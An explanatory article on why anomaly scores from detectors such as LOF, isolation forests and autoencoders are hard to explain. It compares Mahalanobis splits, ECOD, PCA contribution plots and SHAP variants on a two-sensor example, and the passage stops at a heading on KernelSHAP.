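# Explaining black-box anomaly scores with LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, and why the explanations remain correlation-based

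## What is an anomaly score, and what would count as explaining it?

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit the rest of a data set, such as a fraudulent card payment or readings from a worn bearing or a drifting temperature sensor. A detector is the model or formula that does this, usually by giving each observation a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual observations. Most detectors give nothing else, so an engineer who receives an alarm knows that a reading is unusual but not what is unusual about it.

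Several methods from explainable machine learning try to explain an anomaly score. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour near one observation. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among the input variables, or features. Counterfactual methods look for a changed version of the observation that the detector would classify as normal. These explanations are all post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the detector has produced the score. In *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, Diop (2026) complains that SHAP and LIME query the detector thousands of times per observation and still only approximate it. Diop is promoting a rival detector with built-in explanations, but the criticism fairly describes common practice.

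The value of a post hoc explanation depends on whether we need to explain the detector's calculation or the event that triggered the alarm.

### Anomaly, score and threshold

The statistician Douglas Hawkins defined an outlier as an observation that deviates so strongly from the rest of the data that one begins to suspect a different mechanism produced it. Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023) call this the commonly accepted definition in *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection*. The deviation can be measured, but the different mechanism is only a suspicion until an investigation confirms it.

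Formal definitions of an anomaly describe how an observation deviates from normal data and leave out the mechanism that produced it. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) start from the probability density p⁺ of normal data and call an observation x anomalous when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small threshold τ. By this definition, a healthy machine also produces anomalies, though rarely. Some authors reserve "anomaly" for observations from a different process and "outlier" for rare observations from the normal one. If the normal data are cats, a dog is an anomaly and a cat of a rare breed is an outlier. Ruff and colleagues mention this distinction but don't keep it, because the methods for detecting the two are essentially the same. That is reasonable for detection, but it means that a high score alone isn't enough to determine whether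 the process is broken or a normal process produced a rare observation.

In practice, p⁺ is rarely known, so a detector estimates it or computes another quantity that tends to be large where p⁺ is small, such as the negative logarithm of an estimated density. The detector raises an alarm when this score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies. *Anomaly detection using data depth* (2022) says not to expect a universal rule for choosing the threshold, and suggests plotting the values in order and cutting where the curve bends. Companies also change their thresholds as the data or their policies change, so a reading can stop counting as an anomaly even though its score is the same.

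### Four detectors

The oldest of the common scores is the **squared Mahalanobis distance**, which is the squared distance of an observation x from the mean μ, rescaled by the variances and correlations of normal data: (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. With a single variable, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several variables, the score also depends on their correlations. If two quantities normally rise together, a reading with one up and the other down scores high even when neither value is extreme. For Gaussian data, the larger the distance, the lower the probability density. The formula is short enough to read, and statisticians have ways to split the score variable by variable.

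**Local Outlier Factor** (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) defines a point's local density as the inverse of its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, after rounding up very small distances to reduce noise. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the point's own. It is close to 1 deep inside a cluster, and a customary threshold is 1.5. The paper's motivating example is a data set with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. The stray point is closer to its neighbours than points in the loose cluster are to theirs, so any distance cutoff that flags it also flags the loose cluster. LOF can flag it without flagging the loose cluster because the score depends on how a point's density compares with that of its neighbours.

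An **isolation forest** measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest. Each tree takes a random subsample of the data, picks a feature at random, splits the points at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on both parts until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2020, *Interpretable Anomaly Detection with DIFFI*). Unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. If h is a point's average number of splits over all trees, and c is the average expected for a subsample of the size used, the score is 2^(−h/c). For subsamples of 256 points, c is about 10.2, so a point of average depth scores 0.5 and a point that averages four splits scores 0.76.

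An **autoencoder** is a neural network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer, then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on mostly normal data and use the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between input and output, as the score. They assume the network will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely. If all normal points lie on the line where two features are equal, the network learns to rebuild any point on that line with zero error, even one a thousand times further out. They prove this problem exists for linear networks and find the same behaviour in experiments with non-linear ones.

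Anomaly scores from different detectors are not on a common scale. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) points out that LOF returns a ratio of densities, an isolation forest works from path lengths and an autoencoder returns an error, and that such scores are rarely direct estimates of a probability.

### Why the scores are hard to read

A black box is a model whose outputs one can query but whose workings are hidden or too complex to read. LOF counts as one, even though its definition fits on half a page. It merges all the features into a distance before computing any density, and the final ratio also depends on the neighbours of the neighbours, so no part of the score belongs to a particular feature. Amico, Matthews and colleagues (2025) add in *DCFO* that a small move can change which points count as neighbours, making the score jump. In the original LOF paper, Breunig and colleagues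 leave explaining why the outliers are exceptional to future work, and warn that a point may be outlying on only some of its dimensions.

An isolation forest's scores are hard to explain because its trees are built at random. In a random forest, the related method for classification, each split is the one that best separates the labelled classes, so the choice of feature carries information. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, contrast this with an isolation forest, which picks both the feature and the split value at random. One can follow a point down a single tree, but the path mostly reflects these random choices, and the score averages over many such paths.

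An autoencoder's total error is easier to break down, because it is a sum with one term per feature, but the largest term doesn't always belong to the feature with the wrong value. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, points out that the network rebuilds every feature from all the others, so a wrong value in one can spoil the reconstruction of another. Takeishi's experiments applied principal component analysis, in effect a linear autoencoder, to the specifications of cars. In one trial, Takeishi replaced a car's weight with the largest weight in the test data, and engine size had the largest error.

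Better detectors do not seem to solve this problem. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a benchmark on high-dimensional time series, used the per-feature scores of three of its best-performing detectors to locate the affected dimensions. The scores did barely better than random guessing. Results were worst for faults that affected few dimensions (4 or 12 on average) and best for a type that affected about 140. An engineer would presumably most want help locating the faults that affect few dimensions.

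### What makes anomalies harder than classifier decisions

LIME and SHAP became popular as ways to explain supervised models, such as a classifier trained on thousands of loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". Such a model learns from examples of both classes, and anyone can test it on labelled cases it has not seen. In anomaly detection, as Ruff and colleagues note, labelled anomalies often do not exist, and the few available rarely cover all the ways in which things can go wrong. According to Carletti and colleagues, users can't test a detector adequately without labels, so they either trust it blindly or don't use it. Explanations are even harder to check, because that requires a record of *which feature* was at fault, and even data sets that mark the anomalies often lack one.

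Another problem is that anomalies, by definition, lie where data are sparse. Most post hoc methods alter the input and observe how the output changes, and many altered copies of an anomaly will also fall where the detector had little or nothing to learn from. Carletti and colleagues question what such explanations convey for this reason. Bouman and Heskes construct zero-error points that show how strangely a detector can behave in these regions.

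Autoencoders also differ from classifiers in what must be explained. For a classifier, one can ask which inputs led to its prediction, but an autoencoder's score is the gap between its output and its input. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) therefore argues that an explanation must connect to this error, because explaining the reconstructed values alone would not explain the score.

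An explanation of an anomaly score also depends on what the point is compared with. Asking why an applicant defaulted implies a contrast with repayment, whereas asking why a reading is abnormal leaves the comparison open. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a mean daily temperature below freezing, which would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. When Breunig and colleagues ran LOF on the 1998/99 season of the German football league, the third-strongest outlier was Hans-Jörg Butt, a goalkeeper with seven goals. That total would be ordinary for a forward, but Butt was the only goalkeeper to score at all, because he took his team's penalties. LOF compares each point with its nearest neighbours, but a post hoc method has to choose a reference, and a different reference can give a different explanation of the same score.

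### Three questions in one word

Amico and colleagues describe an assembly line where one sensor reports a temperature outside the usual range and LOF flags it. People on the floor will ask why, which could mean at least three different questions.

Users may want to know which inputs raised the score. The answer is an **attribution**, a list of numbers that gives each feature's contribution to the score. SHAP produces attributions, and people commonly read the weights of LIME's simple model in the same way.

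Or they may ask what change would lower the score. The answer is a **counterfactual explanation**, a changed version of the observation that the detector would call normal, usually the one closest to the original. For LOF, Amico and colleagues define it as the point nearest to the outlier among those whose scores do not exceed the threshold. A counterfactual therefore depends on the chosen threshold, unlike an attribution of the raw score.

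The maintenance crew probably wants to know instead what happened on the line to produce this reading. The answer is a **root cause**, the variable whose failed mechanism or measurement produced the anomaly. A mechanism here is the process that sets a variable's value from its direct causes plus independent noise.

Access to the detector is enough to answer the questions about inputs and changes, because both concern a mathematical function. The question about the root cause concerns the factory, and answering it takes knowledge of what influences what, for example in the form of a structural causal model (a causal graph with a mechanism for each variable). Amico and colleagues write that the crew would want to know whether the machine is overheating or the sensor is broken, and they offer the counterfactual as a guide to practical intervention. But in both cases the counterfactual is to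 bring the temperature value back into range. The crew can learn from it how far off the reading is, but not whether to cool the machine or replace the sensor.

Li and colleagues distinguish the anomalies that users care about, the anomalies that the detector can capture, and the reasons that the explanation method gives. In their example, a bank wants to catch fraud, and its detector reacts to unprecedentedly high payments and to payments from new locations. The explanation method attributes an anomaly to the payment happening at midnight. This explanation is not faithful, meaning that it does not correctly describe what the detector does, because the detector does not use the time of payment. "The amount was unprecedented" could be a faithful explanation even if the payment came from an honest customer buying a car. An explanation can therefore be fully faithful to a detector that is wrong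 about the world.

The same survey covers more than 150 papers and classifies methods by six criteria:

- whether the explanation arises before, within or after the detection step
- whether it concerns one observation or the whole model
- whether it works for any detector or only for one type
- whether it points to features, to other observations, or to both
- which technique produces it
- what type of data it can handle

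In this scheme, LIME, for instance, is applied after detection, explains one observation, works with any detector, identifies features, and approximates the detector with a simpler model. The scheme is useful for finding a method that fits a given detector and data set, but less so for finding one that fits a given question. It lists causal inference as one of nine techniques, alongside gradients and visualization, although causal methods may be meant to give a different kind of answer from the others.

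### A two-sensor example

A case small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see. Take two temperature sensors on the same machine, with readings x₁ and x₂ in standardized units, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 in normal operation. Because they measure nearly the same thing, their correlation is 0.8. Assume also that normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance then works out as

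(x₁² − 1.6 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36.

Normal readings score 2 on average, and 99% of them score below 9.21, which can serve as the threshold. The correlation enters through the middle term, which is subtracted. A reading of (1.5, 1.5) scores 2.5, close to the average. A reading of (1.5, −1.5) scores 22.5 because two sensors that normally agree have moved in opposite directions, although each value is ordinary by itself.

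The anomaly to explain is the reading (0, 3). Sensor 1 is at its mean, and sensor 2 is three standard deviations above its own. The score is 9 / 0.36 = 25, and normal operation would produce a score that high about once in 270,000 readings. The same score could result from sensor 2 drifting upward while the machine ran at its usual temperature or, less probably, from sensor 1 being stuck at its usual value while the machine was hot.

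## What can classical statistical detectors explain on their own?

The easiest detector to interpret for the two-sensor machine checks each sensor separately. It computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a reading and its mean, and the usual three-sigma rule raises an alarm when a z-score goes beyond 3. The reading (0, 3) has z-scores of 0 and 3, so the second sensor puts it right at the limit. Adding the squared z-scores gives a single score for the pair, 0 + 9 = 9, and each term is already the attribution for its sensor.

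### Scores that add up over features

Z-scores work poorly for skewed features, because a mean and a standard deviation can't describe a long tail on one side. Histogram-based outlier scores (HBOS) avoid this problem by sorting each feature's values into bins, though someone still has to choose the bins. The score adds up the logarithms of the inverse bin heights across features, so a value in a sparsely filled bin raises it more.

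*ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the bins with tail probabilities. For each feature, it computes the share of the training data at or below the observed value (the left tail) and the share at or above it (the right tail). It then sums the negative logarithms of these shares across features three times, using the left tails, the right tails, and each feature's longer tail. The largest sum is the anomaly score. With exact Gaussian tails, the reading (0, 3) scores 7.3, with 6.6 from sensor 2 and 0.7 from sensor 1.

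Li, Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this on cell samples from breast tumours, with nine features each. In one malignant sample, uniformity of cell size, epithelial cell size and mitoses each reached the 99th percentile of their own scores. A doctor can see this on a simple chart. If the nine features were independent, about 9% of ordinary samples would have at least one feature at or above that percentile, so one such feature would be weak evidence of an anomaly. Three at once is stronger evidence, though less so if those features tend to rise together.

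ECOD doesn't account for that kind of dependence, because adding up the logarithms amounts to treating the features as independent. Li, Zhao and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. In the two-sensor reading (2, −2), each sensor is only two standard deviations from its mean, which happens to a given sensor almost 5% of the time. The squared z-scores add up to 8, the same as for (2, 2), where the sensors agree and the machine is probably just warm. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.4 for (2, 2) and 40 for (2, −2). ECOD can even rank the two readings the wrong way round. It gives (2, 2) a score of 7.6 but usually gives (2, −2) only 3.8, because one value is in a right tail and the other in a left tail, so only one of them adds much to each of the first two sums. Both add much to the third sum only if the training data are skewed in the matching directions.

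In tests on 30 data sets, ECOD had the highest average AUROC of twelve detectors, at 0.824. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. But ECOD did badly on data sets such as Ionosphere and Speech, where the anomalies were not in the tail of any single feature.

### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

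The squared Mahalanobis distance catches (2, −2) because it uses the correlation, but for the same reason its terms no longer belong to one sensor each. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, found a way to divide it up. Let ω_jk be the entries of the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹. Multiplying out the formula for the score gives

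Σ_j Σ_k (x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k) ω_jk.

The terms with j = k concern a single variable. Every mixed term appears twice, once as (j, k) and once as (k, j), so each of the two variables can have one copy. Variable k then receives

φ_k = (x_k − μ_k) · Σ_j ω_jk (x_j − μ_j),

which is its deviation from the mean times the k-th entry of Σ⁻¹(x − μ). The parts add up to the score, and they fall out of the calculation of the score at almost no extra cost. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that the Shapley value, the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP, gives the same split when the mean stands in for absent variables.

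For the two sensors, the formula becomes

φ₁ = x₁(x₁ − 0.8x₂) / 0.36 and φ₂ = x₂(x₂ − 0.8x₁) / 0.36.

The reading (0, 3) splits into (0, 25), so sensor 2 receives the whole score. The reading (2, −2) splits into (20, 20), because each part is 2 × 3.6 / 0.36 = 20.

The bracketed term x₁ − 0.8x₂ is the difference between sensor 1's reading and 0.8x₂, its best prediction from sensor 2. Each part therefore multiplies a variable's distance from its mean by its distance from its prediction. In (0, 3), sensor 1 is 2.4 below its prediction but exactly at its mean, so its part is zero. If sensor 1 had jammed at its usual value while the machine was hot, the split would still assign all 25 points to sensor 2, which was working.

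Parts can also be negative. The reading (1, 3) scores 14.4, with −3.9 from sensor 1 and 18.3 from sensor 2. Sensor 1's part is negative because sensor 1 has risen partway with sensor 2, which makes the reading less unusual than (0, 3).

The split (20, 20) doesn't show whether both sensors are extreme or whether they merely disagree. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser therefore also compute a term for each pair of variables, 2(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)ω_jk. For (2, −2) this is 17.8, which leaves 2.2 of each sensor's 20 points for the sensor itself. For (2, 2) the pair term is −17.8, because the agreement between the sensors lowers the score. The leftover terms depend on the convention used, which here subtracts the full pair term from each sensor's share, and other conventions exist. The sign of the pair term is informative under any convention, and a large positive value means that the combination is unusual.

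All of this assumes that the mean and covariance describe normal operation. In practice they are estimated from data that may contain anomalies, which can distort the estimates enough to go undetected. Suppose that one in ten training readings is a copy of (0, 3). The copies shift the ordinary mean and stretch the ordinary covariance, and the score of (0, 3) falls from 25 to 6.4, below the threshold of 9.21. A robust estimator prevents this. The most common one, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the most compact subset containing at least half of the observations and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset only.

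Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser (2024), in *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data*, extend both the robust estimator and the split of the score to observations that form a grid, such as readings from several sensors at several times. The score can then be divided among the sensors, the times or the individual cells.

### Finding the wrong cells

Most detectors evaluate each row of a data table as a whole. Cellwise outlier detection looks for individual wrong values and estimates what they should have been. This is especially useful for wide tables. If 5% of the cells in a table with 20 columns are wrong at random, about 64% of the rows contain at least one wrong cell. Discarding those rows would throw away mostly good data, and estimators that need at least half of the rows to be clean would fail.

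Mayrhofer and Filzmoser propose two algorithms for marking the variables that make an observation anomalous, and the two can mark different variables in the same observation. In one of their examples, five variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The observation (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5) scores 44.9 against a threshold of 15.1. The first algorithm, SCD, repeatedly moves the variable that contributes most to the score towards its mean until the observation counts as normal. It marks the last three variables, which are furthest from zero. The second, MOE, compares each variable with the value expected from the others. It marks the first two variables because, given the other three, they should be around 2.2.

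So the two algorithms flag entirely different cells for the same observation, and the example has no ground truth to show which is right. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser describe SCD as a global explanation and MOE as a local one. In effect, SCD flags values that are unusual for the data set, while MOE flags values that are unusual given the rest of the row. MOE seems more useful for finding a broken sensor, provided that most of the other sensors work. In Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's simulations, MOE had the best precision in five of six settings, meaning that the largest share of the cells it flagged were actually wrong. SCD found a larger share of the wrong cells when correlations were low to moderate.

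With only two sensors, the rest of the row is just the other sensor's value. In its first step, MOE compares sensor 1 with 2.4 and sensor 2 with 0, and the split changes from (0, 25) to (32, 41). Sensor 1 is now suspect too, but the result doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A third sensor on the same machine would help identify the faulty one more than a better formula would.

### Contribution plots and smearing

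Chemical plants and other factories have long monitored their processes with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which normal data vary most and keeps the first few. The detector reconstructs each reading from these directions alone, and a common anomaly score is the squared reconstruction error. This error is a sum over variables, so engineers plot each variable's share as a bar in a contribution plot.

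The bars are easy to read but can be misleading. For the two sensors, the main direction is the one in which both rise equally. If PCA keeps only that direction, it rebuilds (0, 3) as (1.5, 1.5). Squaring the errors of −1.5 and 1.5 gives each sensor a bar of 2.25, although sensor 1 is at its mean. Engineers call this effect smearing, because a fault in one variable raises the bars of healthy ones.

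More sensors reduce the problem. With three equally correlated sensors and a fault in one, the faulty sensor gets 67% of the total error and the others 17% each. With ten, it gets 90%. But in less symmetrical data, a healthy variable can have the largest error. This can happen when the main directions follow the faulty variable closely, so that PCA reproduces the fault almost perfectly and most of the error falls on other variables. Takeishi's car, whose weight was wrong but whose engine size had the largest error, looks like such a case.

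The Mahalanobis split assigns none of the anomaly score to a variable that is at its mean. This helps if sensor 2 has drifted, because sensor 1 isn't wrongly implicated, but it hides the fault if sensor 1 is stuck at its mean.

### Distances to neighbours

The simplest neighbour-based detector, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), scores a point by its distance to the nearest training points. This score is partly readable because the squared distance to any one neighbour is a sum over features, so an engineer can see where the reading differs from the most similar normal ones. Local Outlier Factor (LOF), also a classical detector, loses even this partial readability when it turns the distances into a ratio of densities. Even a simple distance-based detector can rely on irrelevant detail, so simplicity does not guarantee reliable scores.

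### Does a readable detector cost accuracy?

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) write in *ADBench* that shallow detectors are often easier to interpret, while deep ones (those built on neural networks) cope better with large, high-dimensional data. They ran 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 data sets and found none statistically better than the rest, which gives little support to the idea that deep detectors are more accurate in general. Some deep detectors did worse than shallow ones, which they attributed to the difficulty of training and tuning a network without labels. The type of anomaly mattered more, with LOF best at finding points that were odd only relative to their neighbourhood and kNN best at finding points far from everything else.

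More recent results are less even. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) tested 18 detectors on 47 of the ADBench data sets. They also fixed an error in the benchmark's code, which had duplicated samples in the twelve smallest data sets before splitting them into training and test sets, so most test samples in those data sets had a copy in the training data. Their own detector, FOCUS, adapts TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. The table shows average AUROC, multiplied by 100, for some of the detectors.

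| Detector | Training data with anomalies | Clean training data | Can one split the score by feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOD | 73.9 | 74.2 | Yes |
| HBOS | 74.4 | 77.4 | Yes |
| PCA | 72.5 | 76.7 | Partly |
| Isolation forest | 76.4 | 79.6 | No |
| LOF | 65.4 | 82.9 | No |
| kNN | 73.9 | 85.1 | One neighbour at a time |
| DTE (deep) | 74.3 | 81.5 | No |
| FOCUS (deep, pretrained) | 80.0 | 85.9 | No |

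When the training data contain anomalies, HBOS does as well as DTE, the best of the deep detectors that train from scratch on each data set, and is 5.6 points behind FOCUS. With clean training data, HBOS is 8.5 points behind FOCUS, but kNN, one of the oldest detectors, nearly matches it. Readability therefore seems to reduce detection performance on tabular data, but part of the loss comes from treating features one at a time rather than from using an older method instead of a deep one.

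An average over 47 data sets is also a poor guide to any one of them. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.731 for an autoencoder and 0.637 for ECOD on a bank's marketing data, a larger gap than most of those above. *ICLAD* (2026) reports that studies have not found deep detectors consistently better than strong classical ones on tabular data, while *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) observes that most of the recent top performers are neural.

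For time series, the evidence for deep detectors is weaker, partly because of how researchers measured success. Many used point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags a single moment in it (*PaAno*, 2026). *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (Alves, Martins and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used deep detector with plain PCA on data from 28 servers, with 100 runs per server and the same rules for both. PCA performed about as well, and better without point adjustment. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work which found that leading deep detectors had effectively learned linear mappings, which simple methods can reproduce.

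However, eight popular benchmarks contain no anomalies like (2, −2). In *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) checked whether each labelled anomaly took any single sensor outside its normal range (three standard deviations) and whether it changed the correlations between sensors. Of the 373 anomalies long enough to test, none changed only the correlations.

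In anomalies where correlations also changed, at least one sensor was out of range, meaning beyond three standard deviations, for 79% to 100% of the time on average on six of the eight benchmarks. Chance can't explain deviations this persistent. If the data were Gaussian, a stretch of 100 moments with 25 sensors would have only about seven out-of-range readings by chance.

Success on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a detector can ignore correlations. Pinet and colleagues built artificial anomalies that left each sensor's own distribution intact and broke only the relations between sensors. Detectors that treated the sensors separately scored close to chance, with AUROC between 0.47 and 0.60. The best detector was still a simple one, a linear autoencoder equivalent to PCA that processed all sensors together. It scored 0.97 for one kind of anomaly and 0.84 for the other, beating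 two recent deep detectors, including one designed to model relations between sensors. However, these were simple artificial signals, and real machines may have relations that no linear model can capture.

### Readable models or learned features

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models in decisions such as bail and credit. Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some places, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also disputed that black boxes are generally more accurate. On tables with meaningful columns, careful work on the data often lets a simple model match a black box's accuracy, and a readable model makes errors in the data easier to find.

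The point about faithfulness applies fully to anomaly scores, but the claim about accuracy applies less well. The results of Bershtman and Cohen suggest an average gap of several points, and Rudin's remedy of refining a simple model until it catches up requires labels to measure progress, which are usually missing in anomaly detection. But without labels, a company also can't show that a black box would do better on its data, so a readable detector is a sensible place to start.

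The usual objection to classical methods is that they handle complex data poorly. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) says they are simple and interpretable but struggle with nonlinear patterns and high dimensionality. Mathonsi and van Zyl (2022), in *Statistics and Deep Learning-based Hybrid Model for Interpretable Anomaly Detection*, likewise argue for using deep networks because they can learn features and scale to many dimensions. They also warn that a network can learn from spurious effects such as noise or watermarks, which would then mislead any search for the root cause. As a compromise, they combine exponential smoothing, a classical forecasting method, with a small neural network.

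The argument for learned features is hard to dispute for images. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, and its covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries to estimate. Even with enough data to estimate them, learning that one pixel is two standard deviations too bright would not be a useful explanation. Han and colleagues ran their tabular detectors on images only after a pretrained network had converted each image into a list of learned features. One can split a Mahalanobis score among these features, but they have no names. The argument is much weaker for a machine with a few dozen labelled sensors.

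Some researchers try to keep complex features and make the detector's structure readable instead. *Cross-Resolution Analytic Four-Type Interpretable Isolation Forest (CRAFTIIF)* (Smits, 2026) computes hundreds of features from each stretch of sensor data by comparing it with short wave patterns. Four isolation forests then each detect one type of anomaly, namely isolated spikes, lasting shifts in level, changes of rhythm, or broken correlations between sensors. A fifth detects unusual combinations of the other four scores. The forest that raises the alarm is meant to indicate the type of anomaly to the engineer.

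Smits argues that adding SHAP to a single large forest couldn't do this. A high importance for one feature might reflect a spike, a level shift, normal variation or a quirk of the data set, and we can't tell which from the number alone. This criticism is fair when the features are wavelet coefficients, but weaker when they are plain sensor readings.

Using separate forests doesn't appear to reduce accuracy. Across 19 data sets, CRAFTIIF scored 0.463 on VUS-PR, a measure of precision and recall that doesn't depend on a threshold. PCA, the best of the 24 detectors in the original benchmark, scored 0.329, but those detectors ran on default settings. A single forest given all of CRAFTIIF's features did worse on average than the separate forests. Leaving correlations between sensors out of the features didn't change average accuracy, as expected if these benchmarks contain few anomalies that only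 correlations reveal.

The labels are less clear-cut than one would expect from the design. On one set of server data, anomalous stretches scored between 18 and 55 times as high as normal ones in all four forests, so an alarm there would hardly single out one type. The forest for broken correlations also receives features from all four kinds of wave pattern, and a large spike could presumably trigger it. Knowing an anomaly's type also isn't enough to tell which sensor to check. For broken correlations, Smits adds a list of the sensor pairs whose correlation changed most. For (2, −2), this list would point to both sensors, as the Mahalanobis split does.

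## How does SHAP divide an anomaly score among the features?

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser could split the squared Mahalanobis distance exactly because they had its formula. We have no such formula for a black-box detector, but we can run it on altered readings and compare the scores. SHAP uses these comparisons to divide the score among the features by the same rule from game theory, the Shapley value. The rule is simple to apply once we know what the score would be without a given feature, but that is hard to decide, and different choices give different attributions.

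### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who earn something together to share it. Let N be the set of all n players, and let v(S) be what a group S of them can earn by itself. Player i then receives

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The last factor is what player i adds by joining the group S. If the players arrive in random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before player i. A player's share is therefore the average of what the player adds over all possible orders of arrival. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

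φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares add up to what all the players earn together (efficiency).
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share (symmetry).
- A player who never adds anything gets nothing (dummy).
- If the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in each (additivity).

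Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings, and called the result SHAP. Some earlier methods had also used Shapley values to explain models. Lundberg and Lee showed that these methods, as well as LIME and several others, explain an output as a sum of one number per feature. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions closely related to the axioms above.

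The proof assumes that v is already defined. But a detector built for two temperatures can't score one, so v(S) has to be defined for cases where some features are absent. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the values of the features in S, which is conditional replacement. This expectation is hard to compute, so they simplify it. If the features are independent, the absent ones can be drawn from their overall distribution, which is marginal replacement. If the model is also linear, the absent features can simply be set to their means.

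For a linear model with independent features, all three versions give each feature the same attribution, which is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Anomaly scores are rarely linear, because values that are too low and values that are too high both raise them. The features are also rarely independent, and many anomalies break the usual relation between them.

### Four attributions for one reading

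The reading (0, 3) from the two-sensor example scores 25. For each of four definitions of v, the table shows v for every combination of known sensors and the attribution given by the two-player formula.

| Stand-in for an absent sensor | Neither known | Only sensor 1 | Only sensor 2 | Both | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mean | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | (0, 25) |
| Marginal replacement | 2 | 2.8 | 27.8 | 25 | (−1, 24) |
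| Conditional replacement | 2 | 1 | 10 | 25 | (7, 16) |
| Value that gives the lowest score | 0 | 0 | 9 | 25 | (8, 17) |

If SHAP replaces a sensor's reading with its mean, replacing sensor 1 doesn't change the score, because sensor 1 is already at its mean. SHAP therefore assigns the whole score to sensor 2, as in the Mahalanobis split.

Marginal replacement gives sensor 1 a random value from normal operation while sensor 2 stays at 3. The score is then (x₁² − 4.8x₁ + 9) / 0.36. Since x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, the score averages 10 / 0.36 = 27.8, more than the actual score of 25. The observed value of sensor 1 is slightly less anomalous than a random one, so its share is negative.

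Conditional replacement fills in sensor 1 with a value that fits sensor 2's reading. When sensor 2 reads 3, sensor 1 should be around 2.4, and the score averages 10. The order in which we learn the two values now matters a lot. If we learn first that sensor 1 reads 0, the expected score falls from 2 to 1, because 0 is a very ordinary temperature. If we already know that sensor 2 reads 3, learning sensor 1's value raises the expected score from 10 to 25. Sensor 1's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, −1 and 15, which is 7.

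*On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) proposed the last definition specifically for anomaly scores. This definition sets the absent features to the values that minimize the score. With sensor 2 fixed at 3, the lowest score is 9, when sensor 1 is 2.4. The paper's method searches only near the original reading, whereas the table allows the sensors' whole range.

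The attributions in the first and last rows add up to 25, and those in the other two add up to 23. The totals differ because Shapley values distribute the difference between the score and v(∅), the score with no sensor known. With marginal and conditional replacement, v(∅) is 2, the average normal score. For a Gaussian distribution, the conditional score always equals the lowest reachable score plus one point for each absent sensor, so each attribution in (7, 16) is exactly one point lower than in (8, 17).

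Mayrhofer and Filzmoser defend mean replacement partly because, they say, it gives the same distance as leaving out the absent variables. That is true only when the absent variables are uncorrelated with the others. A detector that monitored only sensor 2 would give the reading 3 a score of 3² = 9, but mean replacement gives 25. Minimizing the score over the absent variables gives 9, so it better matches what "absent" should mean.

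Sensor 2 ranks first in all four attributions. But with the machine and detector unchanged, an engineer would probably ignore sensor 1 if its attribution were −1, and might check both sensors if it were 8.

### What KernelSHAP computes, and what it costs

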